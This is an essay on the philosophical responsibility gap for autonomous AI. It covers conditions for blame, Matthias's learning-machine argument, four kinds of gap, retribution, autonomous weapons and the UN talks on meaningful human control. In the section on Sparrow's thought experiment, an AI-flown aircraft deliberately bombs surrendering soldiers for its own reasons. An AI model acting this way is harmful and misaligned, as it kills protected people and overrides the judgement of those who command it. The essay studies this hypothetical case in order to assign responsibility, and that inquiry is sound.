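# Human control and the responsibility gap: can people be held responsible for what autonomous AI systems decide?

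## What does it take to hold someone responsible?

A responsibility gap arises when an artificial system causes a harm for which blame seems fitting, but no human can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) surveys its later uses, which range from self-driving cars to weapons that pick their own targets and software that diagnoses cancer. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist and, if they do, what would close them. Most of that debate depends on ideas about responsibility that are not specific to machines, so it is easiest to start with an ordinary accident.

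Suppose a woman is driving downhill at a sensible speed when a cyclist pulls out. She presses the brake pedal, but the brakes fail and the car hits him. "Responsible" has at least five senses, and she may be responsible in some of them but not in others.

She certainly caused the injury. But causing harm requires very little, and even small children often do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They undoubtedly helped cause the explosion, but that doesn't settle whether they are to blame.

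"Responsible" can also mean having a duty. Drivers have a duty to keep their brakes working, and a garage that services a car has a duty to do it properly. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this forward-looking responsibility. Once the time for doing the duty has passed, we can look back and ask whether the driver or garage did it, and whether they deserve praise or blame.

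A person is answerable when others can rightly ask them to explain and justify what happened. The cyclist can ask the driver about her brakes, and if she replies that the garage checked them last Tuesday, that answer may clear her of blame, though she was still answerable. Da Silva reports that some philosophers treat the duty to explain or apologise as a form of responsibility in its own right. If they are correct, finding someone who can explain a harm doesn't guarantee that anyone is to blame for it.

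Blameworthiness means being a fair target of blame, and most of the literature on responsibility gaps is about responsibility in this sense. Legal liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. Under strict liability, a court may order someone to pay for the cyclist's injuries even if that person did nothing wrong, so deciding who must pay does not always settle who is to blame.

### Three conditions, and what defeats blame

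Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give three conditions for the driver to be blameworthy. She must be a moral agent, she must have had control over what she did or over its consequences, and she must have known, or should have known, that it was wrong or would do unacceptable harm. They add that philosophers widely accept all three conditions but disagree about the details. Other authors count the conditions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), for example, has only two, control and knowledge, but their content is much the same.

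A moral agent can recognize moral reasons and act on them. Following John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, philosophers often treat these as two abilities, receptivity and reactivity to moral reasons. Normal adults have both, but young children don't yet have enough of either to be moral agents.

Control is harder to define. The obvious definition is that the agent could have done something else, but Harry Frankfurt published a famous counterexample in 1969. Jones is deciding whether to do something. Black wants him to do it and will interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never interferes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics dispute whether the example removes every alternative. Fischer and Ravizza accept it and conclude that responsibility requires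 "guidance control", which means that the action came from a process that was the agent's own and of a kind that responds to reasons. A hypnotised person lacks this control because they would behave the same way whatever reasons there were.

The driver with no brakes passes the test of responding to reasons, as far as her own movements go, because she saw the cyclist and pressed the pedal. But the car no longer responded to her foot. A person can therefore lose control of a machine while still fully in control of herself.

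A minority of philosophers, including George Sher and Angela Smith, reject the control condition and hold that people can be blameworthy for things outside their control. On views like Smith's, blame depends on whether the thing reflects the person's own judgements about what matters. If that is correct, showing that someone lacked control isn't enough to clear them. Rejecting the condition probably does less to close the responsibility gap than it seems to, though, since a harm caused by a machine may reflect nobody's judgements.

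The knowledge condition includes what a person should have known, and that standard changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It spread much faster than he had expected. Today nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse, but worms were new then, and it is debatable whether he was negligent when people in his field had so little experience of them. What a person ought to foresee depends partly on what others have already learnt from past failures, and with a new technology they may not have learnt much.

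A person who does something normally wrong may not be to blame for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks sort the reasons into justifications, excuses and exemptions. A person has a justification when a weightier duty overrides the one they broke. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's example, a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because his own mother needs urgent care, so he does nothing wrong. An excuse is a feature of the situation that removes blame, such as dizziness, coercion or ignorance that isn't the person's own fault. If the brakes failed without warning, the driver has an excuse, and arguably two, because she lacked both control and knowledge.

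An exemption concerns what kind of agent someone is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others can still demand decent behaviour from a person with an excuse, but that person turns out not to have flouted the demand. With a young child, who is exempt, the demand itself makes little sense. Most authors consider today's machines exempt too. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take as their working assumption that an autonomous machine is a "minimal agent", which can have goals and act on them but does not grasp moral reasons.

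Having nobody to blame is not always a problem. If a storm flattens a house after everyone took reasonable precautions, all sides agree, as Da Silva points out, that it would be unreasonable for the owner to expect a culprit, even if they want one. A sudden brake failure that no driver, mechanic or manufacturer could have prevented seems to be bad luck of the same kind. For there to be a responsibility gap, blame has to be fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who deny that gaps exist, define one as a case in which an artificial agent did something "for which blame is fitting" and no human being is blameworthy for it. Anyone who thinks a particular robot accident is more like the storm will therefore say that it leaves no gap.

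### The drunk driver

A man drinks all evening and then drives home. When a pedestrian steps into the road, he reacts too slowly to stop. If we consider only that moment, he has the same excuse as the woman with no brakes, because he lacks control over the car, but almost nobody would accept it from him.

We can blame the drunk driver because he had control earlier. While he was still sober, he could have left the car at home, and he knew what drinking and driving can lead to. This is indirect blame, which is blame for an outcome that a person couldn't control at the time but could have prevented by an earlier choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar general principle from Carolina Sartorio. If an agent is responsible for one thing, that thing causes a second, and the agent meets the knowledge condition, then the agent is also responsible for the second.

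So blame can be traced back to an earlier choice only if that choice was blameworthy and the person had enough foresight. If someone had secretly poured vodka into the man's orange juice and he had noticed nothing, the crash would have been identical, but he would have made no bad choice to trace the blame to. An earlier choice can also count against the woman. If she had ignored a brake warning light for a month, her helplessness on the hill would no longer excuse her.

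Indirect blame requires some foresight, but it is hard to settle how specific that foresight must be. A drunk driver can be blamed for hitting a pedestrian even though he couldn't have foreseen hitting that person on that street, because he could foresee that type of accident. But if the type is described loosely enough, such as "something might go wrong", almost anyone could foresee it, and people who did nothing unusual would be indirectly to blame. Where to draw the line matters a lot for anyone who builds or switches on a machine without knowing exactly what it will do.

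### Systems that act without a human deciding

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. The word can mislead philosophers, who call a person autonomous if, roughly, they act on thoughts and motives that are authentically their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing notes that computer scientists usually mean only that a system can do complex tasks by itself for long periods in unpredictable surroundings. A system can be autonomous in this sense without having any moral agency.

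Engineers describe the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop approves each action before the system takes it, a human on the loop watches and may intervene, and a human out of the loop neither approves actions nor watches them. The operator is whoever uses or supervises the system while it runs, and the developers are the people and firms that design, train and sell it.

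Cars show how much these positions can differ in practice. The usual scale for driving automation runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation on any road a human could manage). It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for responsibility.

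At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the human is still the driver and has to watch the road and the system the whole time. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarises this as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within certain conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, but in the chart's words "you must be available to take over upon request".

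SAE International explains the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can hear and react to without having watched it. The human at Level 3 only needs to be receptive in this way, and the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after a request to take over. The human at Level 2 must notice problems without waiting for an alarm. In the standard's example, a faulty part makes a Level 2 car pull slightly to the left when it brakes, and the driver notices and corrects it.

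The driver from the hill would be in a stranger position in a Level 3 car. She would have no obligation to monitor the road, and some systems may let her read or watch a video, according to *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American car industry's trade association. But the guide also warns that, in rare cases, she may have to take over after a mechanical failure even if the car has not asked her to. SAE International limits this to failures that are evident to the person in the seat. For example, she should notice a burst tyre pulling the car sideways, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror.

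A Level 2 driver is plainly on the loop. A Level 3 user who is reading her email isn't watching the road but isn't quite off duty, so none of the three terms, "in", "on" or "out of the loop", describes her well. The levels don't determine her responsibility either. SAE International calls them "technical rather than legal", and they describe the role the design gives the human, whether or not the human fills it. A Level 2 driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. Blame depends on whether she could have filled that role, which is a separate question.

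### Many hands

Long before self-driving cars, it was hard to assign blame when many people had each contributed a little to a harm. Da Silva traces this "problem of many hands" to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson. For example, nearly two hundred people drowned when a ferry sank in the English Channel in March 1987. The official inquiry found the company's checking and management extremely sloppy, but the courts identified nobody, ashore or on board, whose individual fault seemed serious enough to match the disaster.

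The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients over two years in the 1980s, which contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the causes as software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability, and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had got used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages because there were so many and most were irrelevant to patients' safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person because each failure might have been harmless without the others.

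Groups can also make decisions that none of their members support. Da Silva retells Philip Pettit's example of three workers who own a firm and must decide whether to cut everyone's pay to fund safety measures. Under their rules, the cut goes through only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. If each worker says no to a different question, every question passes by two votes to one. The firm then cuts pay even though all three workers, going by their own answers, were against it. An employee who feels wronged can't point to anyone who supported the decision.

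The problem of many hands overlaps with the responsibility gap but is distinct from it. In the ferry and Therac-25 cases, many people could have acted differently, but each one's share of blame looks too small or too hard to establish. That problem can arise without AI. A responsibility gap could in principle arise with only one person involved, if the system did something that person could neither foresee nor stop.

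Many people usually have a part in an autonomous system, including designers, managers, testers, sellers and regulators. The system also does some of the selecting and acting itself, but on the usual view it is exempt from blame. The humans are moral agents, so the doubt is about whether they meet the other two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. The person in the driver's seat and the engineer who trained the software a year earlier are in very different positions, so we need to ask which condition the system threatens for each of them.

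## Why might nobody be responsible for what an autonomous system does?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that both the manufacturer and the operator lose control over a machine that learns. His examples are lifts, a planetary rover and a robot dog. He treats knowledge as part of control, so a person controls an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives based on them.

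1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they can't control what they can't predict.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by listing what the machine will do.
3. Some machines change their own rules while in use, so no manual can list what they will do.
4. The user of such a machine therefore lacks enough control over it, and so does the maker.
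5. When the machine causes harm, neither of them is responsible.

Matthias barely discusses whether the machine itself could be responsible, because he thinks the problem is about the humans. He treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, but his argument is easiest to assess as an argument about blame.

Normally we hold the user responsible as long as the machine works as the maker specified, and the maker responsible if it doesn't. Matthias thinks this division follows control. The user knows from the manual what the machine will do, so he can handle it predictably, and he accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. Common knowledge can take the place of a written manual. Candles don't come with instructions, but everyone knows what they do, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer,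 because nobody expects candles to explode.

### The lift that strands an executive

Some tall office buildings have lifts that learn from the traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, a good system will learn to keep idle lifts there, and it will have to learn to stop when the conference ends. Matthias imagines that such a lift leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money.

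The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own program's settings since the sale to suit the building. Its engineers may even have a mathematical proof that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but the proof doesn't show how long this executive would wait that morning. The same reasoning applies to the building's manager, who switched the lift on as instructed and gave no command that caused the delay.

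Matthias also rejects statistical knowledge as a basis for responsibility. He argues that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible for one. I think he dismisses this knowledge too quickly. A drunk driver also knows only the odds of a crash, and we still blame him because taking that risk was wrong. Similarly, the manufacturer's responsibility depends on whether selling the lift was a wrongful risk. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a maker who hid the dangers might be responsible for selling lifts of this type. So his argument applies only to makers who tested the lift properly and warned their customers.

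If the maker was careful, though, the delay starts to look like bad luck. Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. In one example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. He then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself, using stored video of terrain it has already crossed and estimates of how hard each stretch was to cross. It falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision depended on data the vehicle had gathered on Mars.

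In both versions a vehicle is lost and no human is at fault, but in the second, software chose the route. Matthias needs this difference to turn an accident into a responsibility gap, but he doesn't really explain why it should. His robot dog is a better example. The dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping round the apartment it runs into a small child and injures him. Because there is a victim, it is easier to feel that someone ought to answer for what happened.

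The lung-cancer example fits the argument worst. The software looks for cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took much less care to avoid false alarms, which can cost healthy patients money and cause them a great deal of distress. Matthias says the programmer did the best he could, and that we can't demand a human check because the machine is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. That may well excuse the programmer, but the designers knew about the false alarms and chose to accept them, and nothing in the example depends on the software learning after installation. The designers can explain and defend their choice to a patient, so they are at least answerable for it.

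### Errors as part of learning

Matthias's lift uses reinforcement learning. It tries out actions, measures the results and adjusts itself. To find out whether waiting on the 34th floor reduces delays, it has to try waiting there, and sometimes that turns out badly. Such errors are unavoidable, and Matthias calls them a precondition of learning and "not merely a product flaw". In traditional software, every error is some programmer's error, but the designer of a learning system has to permit errors for it to improve.

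If that is right, a machine's error no longer shows that somebody made a mistake. But designers can still rule out some errors. An engineer could prevent the lift from keeping anyone waiting for more than five minutes, whatever it had learnt, though this would make it less efficient. The lift would still be unpredictable within that limit, but a half-hour wait would be an ordinary defect for which we could blame the manufacturer. Such limits are easy to write for waiting times and much harder to write for a robot dog, because designers have to think of a behaviour, such as galloping, before they can forbid it.

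Matthias concludes that society must either give up machines of this kind or accept a responsibility gap. He considers giving them up unrealistic, because programs simple enough for people to verify can't handle jobs like traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration. Supervision doesn't solve the problem when the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, or when it works too fast. For example, nobody could direct sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time. He ends by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation, rather than recommending that society be content with the gap.

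Another option is to let a machine learn, then stop the learning and test the machine before releasing it. Matthias thought this unworkable wherever the surroundings keep changing, but companies release most large AI models this way today.

### Does the argument fit systems that have stopped learning?

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These mostly stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, notes that telling a model it did well in a chat does not alter its weights. One obstacle to updating them is that new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on AI agents, also cites cost and complexity as reasons why most agents run on models with fixed weights. So the premise that the machine changes its own rules in use, read literally, is false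 of the best-known AI systems.

Fixed weights also allow something a little like an operating manual. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released model accumulates, including benchmark results, integration tests, a review by people who try to make it misbehave, and increasingly, outside approval. All of these apply to one exact version, so the paper identifies losing certification as the main drawback of letting a model keep learning. But test results only show how the model handled a sample of inputs, which makes them a poor substitute for the manual Matthias wanted, a list of everything the model will do in normal use.

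No such list is possible for a language model, even one that doesn't learn in use. People can type anything into it, while a lift has only a few buttons, and nobody can work out from the weights what it will do with a new input. Matthias recognised this second problem. He called neural networks black boxes because people can discover what a trained network has learnt only by testing it, and that remains true after training ends. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, point out that others have since traced responsibility gaps to opacity or complexity, whether or not the system teaches itself. For most current language models, I think this explains the gap better than learning in use does.

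Who has an excuse depends partly on why the system is unpredictable. The lift's maker can say that the lift changed after the sale. The developer of a frozen model can't say this, because the model would have responded to any given input the same way on the day of release, apart from some deliberate randomness in its answers. The developer can say only that no test could have covered every input. Even if that is true, the developer knew some inputs were untested and decided when to stop testing. This excuse is weaker than the one Matthias gave the lift's maker, though it could still hold for a harm that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed.

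Learning in use is also returning through other methods. *Memento-Skills* describes agents whose model stays frozen while they write what they have learnt to an external memory and look it up later. The vehicle on Mars similarly relied on records it had made after its programmer no longer controlled it. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, describes AI companies as betting that a model could take in months of work experience as part of its input, with no change to its weights. If either method becomes common, developers will again be able to say that the agent that caused the harm differed somewhat from the one they tested.

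Factories already need models that keep learning. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of Bosch data to study software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance. Over that time the models had to learn 25 product configurations without forgetting the earlier ones that were still in production. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. This supports Matthias's claim that giving up learning is expensive. It gives less support to his claim about control, because engineers could in principle test each updated model before the factory relies on it, while the lift in his example is never stopped for testing.

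Some recent versions of the argument require too much control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents create a responsibility gap because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But nobody has complete control over an ordinary car either, and drivers are still responsible for most of what their cars do. Matthias's own premise requires only enough control, though it is hard to say how much is enough, and his paper gives no measure.

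### Four gaps instead of one

The gap discussed so far is the lack of a person to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is only one of at least four responsibility gaps, each with several causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Main causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | Many people and components interact, and unpredictable or opaque software gives each person a genuine excuse | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
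| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | Opaque software, long chains of decisions, trade secrecy | A doctor can't tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis that she made with AI |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public officials to a forum that can question and judge them | Discretion moves from officials to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms | A contractor can't or won't explain why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits |
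| Active responsibility | People who know their duties to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil them | Unclear professional roles, poor training, pressure from superiors | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy isn't her concern |

Only the culpability gap is a responsibility gap in the sense defined earlier. The two accountability gaps are failures of answerability, and they can occur even when nobody has done anything wrong. If the doctor's diagnosis is correct, she isn't to blame for anything, but her patient still can't find out the reasons for it. Active responsibility is forward-looking, like the driver's duty to maintain her brakes, and a gap in it doesn't automatically excuse anyone. The manager who has never considered privacy may be at fault for her ignorance, and if so she is to blame for the harm that follows.

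The gaps affect each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if the people who build and run these systems can usually escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, which makes the active gap worse. And people who never have to explain what they are doing are less likely to notice the harm they might cause.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias put too much weight on learning. Bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, through the problem of many hands. Even simple software can create gaps in public accountability. When an agency replaces caseworkers with software, the people who turn the law into code gain much of the caseworkers' discretion but usually work out of public view. Data then passes between several organisations, and a citizen with a wrong entry in her file may not know whom to ask. All of this can happen with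 a program that applies fixed rules, as it did in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by averaging people's incomes.

I find this persuasive for the accountability gaps. It is less clear for culpability, because in a bureaucracy with simple software, someone could usually have read the rules and seen the problem. Nobody can read the rules of opaque software, so a genuine excuse is more likely.

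### When people want someone to punish

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes a different kind of gap, the retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit to punish. As robots take on more work, they will cause more harm. But robots lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and their makers will often not deserve it either.

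He separates it from the problem of compensation, which he considers fairly easy to solve. Strict liability or an insurance fund would compensate the victims, but neither would provide anyone who deserves to suffer for what happened.

Punishment in Danaher's sense requires that someone intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent about it, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough. A retribution gap can therefore exist even when somebody is to blame. Suppose a large team builds a robot that kills a worker, and several of the engineers were slightly careless. Each deserves some blame, but their combined blame may fall far short of what people expect after a death.

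Danaher raises an objection to his own argument. Retributivists believe in punishing people who deserve it, so if nobody deserves punishment, a consistent retributivist has nothing to complain about. Danaher agrees, but he worries about what people will do when their desire to punish is frustrated. They may punish a scapegoat, or lose trust in courts that never find a culprit. He adds that the gap might help opponents of retribution win support for other approaches to crime, which some readers will consider a benefit.

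Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that anger evolved because punishing had useful effects, so the feeling that a punishment is deserved is poor evidence that it is. If so, there may be no moral gap, only an urge to punish that people ought to manage, much as they try to manage unconscious prejudice. As an example of this urge, he describes how people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

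Danaher predicted that people would mostly blame the robot's makers rather than the robot. Experiments since then suggest that many people are willing to blame the machine. Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story, based on Robert Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons, in which an aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers. Some participants read a version with a human pilot, and others read one in which an AI system flew the aircraft. They judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found that people showed considerable willingness to hold the AI system morally responsible, and that they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

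The gap may still remain. The participants rated responsibility in a short story, and a grieving family may react differently. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews studies in which people said they wanted to punish an AI system but doubted that this would work as retribution or as a deterrent. Blaming the machine may also let a guilty person escape blame. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies in which people blamed an AI system more when they saw it as having something like a human mind. Danaher had already noted the danger that a company could design its robots to attract blame that belongs to the company.

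Danaher has since come to think that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. In a 2023 Irish Times article, *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he said that leaving some tragic choices to a machine, such as which patient gets the last ventilator, could spare doctors a lasting moral stain. Matthias, interviewed for the same article, disagreed. He would rather roll dice, which are at least random, because an AI system's choice reflects somebody's values without revealing whose.

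## Who is responsible for an attack by an autonomous weapon?

The story about the bombed soldiers that Kneer and Christen gave their participants comes from *Killer Robots*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft flown by an AI system that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system knows the situation and acts for reasons, such as to avoid having to guard prisoners or to frighten other soldiers, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when an AI system does it.

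These details make it hard to treat the deaths as bad luck, like the house flattened by a storm. Sparrow also argues that a war can be fought justly only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing an enemy, he says, we treat that enemy like vermin. The dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for killing them and why. The rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians has little force unless we can say who is responsible for an attack that breaks it. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

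### Programmer, commander or machine?

If the programmers were negligent, we can blame them. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the people who send it into battle take on that risk. And the more a weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

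The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery to fire is responsible for the deaths caused by shells that land off target, even though he didn't intend them. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but not for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Armies buy "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more often than shells do, so being autonomous can't just mean being unpredictable. Sparrow takes it to mean that the officer's orders influence what the weapon does without determining it. He argues that once a machine really chooses its targets, it is no longer fair to hold the officer responsible for the deaths. This step depends on what counts as really choosing, which Sparrow admits he can't define precisely.

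The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that being morally responsible means being a fitting target of punishment, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, and if we would owe it compensation on finding out that it was innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet these conditions.

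Sparrow argues that a machine could decide enough to clear the officer but not enough to be blamed itself. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders don't control but don't understand the morality of their actions well enough to be responsible for them. He expects robot weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper in the same journal, rejects his argument as incoherent and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

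An army could declare the officer responsible, but then it would sometimes punish officers for things they could not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer, and that armies should therefore not use them.

Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow doesn't expect such a requirement to last. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the radio link between the weapon and its overseer. Once one country can do without human approval, the others will have a strong incentive to follow. Approval may also mean less than it seems to, because a pilot whose computer labels another aircraft as hostile is relying on the machine's judgement.

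### What a commander should have known

Human soldiers also make choices that their orders don't determine, yet their commander can be responsible for their crimes under a doctrine called command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, this doctrine applies to a military commander whose forces commit crimes because he failed to control them properly. It also requires that he knew or should have known about the crimes and didn't do what he reasonably could to prevent them or report them for prosecution.

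The moral idea behind this legal rule also applies to the drunk driver. Suppose tests had shown that Sparrow's aircraft sometimes ignores white flags. An officer who read the results and sent it against troops who were likely to surrender would have known about the danger, and one who never asked for the results should have known. If the aircraft had already bombed one surrendering unit, an officer who sent it out again the next day would have no excuse, because he could have grounded it.

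Criminal law is hard to apply to attacks by autonomous weapons. Command responsibility covers crimes committed by a commander's forces, but most crimes require a guilty mind, and a court is unlikely to find that a machine has one. Prosecutors might instead have to charge the commander with a crime of his own. However, war crimes usually require intent and knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless might escape conviction even though he is morally to blame.

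Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command solves the problem by spreading responsibility across its ranks. The officer who launched the aircraft is then only one of the people to consider, along with those who approved it and those who wrote the rules for its use. This resembles the problem of many hands, but armies are better placed to handle it than most organisations because they assign duties to particular ranks in advance. Schulzke's reply works best when somebody neglected one of these duties. If everyone did their job and the aircraft still bombed the soldiers, there may be nobody to blame.

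A commander might also be to blame for using an unpredictable weapon. The laws of war already require him to take feasible precautions and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. If he has no idea how often the weapon attacks the wrong people, he can't judge whether the harm would be disproportionate, so using it near civilians is reckless. If careful tests show that it rarely does so, launching it is much more like firing artillery, because he accepts a known risk. Sparrow's gap then remains mainly where a well-tested weapon that the army had good reason to trust does something terrible of a kind nobody had foreseen.

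The example of child soldiers supports this reply better than it supports Sparrow's argument. He says that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians. But a commander who arms children commits a serious wrong, and he can foresee that they will kill people they shouldn't. Sparrow could answer that the commander is to blame for recklessness, not murder. That may be true, and it would leave something like Danaher's retribution gap, where people deserve less blame than the deaths seem to call for.

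### A human decision for each attack?

The British campaign group Article 36 responded to these worries by calling for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, so that humans, not computers, stay in control of the relevant decisions and remain morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that the principle also answers the objections that machines can't yet tell soldiers from civilians well enough and that it is wrong to let any machine decide who dies, however good it is.

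Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" chose "control" because "judgment" sounded more passive and "in the loop" was ambiguous. They added "meaningful" to rule out token involvement, such as a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The phrase became popular before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required, so governments and engineers had to start without one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory is that a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and that its actions must be traceable to at least one human.

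One dispute is about when the human has to decide. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Roorda thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve meaningful human control if planners follow them correctly and choose suitable weapons. Asaro and O'Connell insist that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

Suppose planners want to destroy enemy air defences. They choose an area with no civilian radar, let the weapon search there for an hour, and restrict it to one type of military radar. On Roorda's view, the planners have controlled the attack by making these decisions. On Asaro's view, somebody must also authorise the strike on a particular radar shortly before it happens.

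The planners seem responsible for destroying a radar even if they didn't know which one the weapon would find, just as the drunk driver is responsible without knowing whom he will hit. But Sparrow's soldiers were legitimate targets until they laid down their weapons, which they could have done after the planning ended. Even good planning can't protect people who surrender unless the weapon can recognise surrender or someone can still call off the attack. Asaro's view is therefore more plausible when the targets are people, and Roorda's when they are radars or incoming missiles. Asaro's requirement also has a weakness, because an operator with two seconds and no independent information may do little more than press a button when prompted.

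### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the treaty's group of governmental experts, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates have disagreed about what this means. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's Dutch chair asked them whether the laws of war always require direct control while a weapon selects and attacks its target, or whether "context-appropriate" allows people to exercise control earlier and less directly. Asaro and Roorda disagree about much the same question.

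The phrase also doesn't specify which human must have control. An earlier text, described in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, required states to ensure that "a human operator or commander" exercised judgement over the operational context, partly through limits on the weapon and its use. The duty still fell on the state, which could choose the person. The later drafts also require states to ensure human responsibility and accountability, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

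The August 2026 draft of the group's final report includes a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, according to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). It also requires the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ban would make it harder for a commander to use unpredictability as an excuse, because using a weapon whose effects he could not anticipate would itself break the rule.

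The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript, but left open whether the rules should be binding. That question went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty's 128 parties can act only by consensus.

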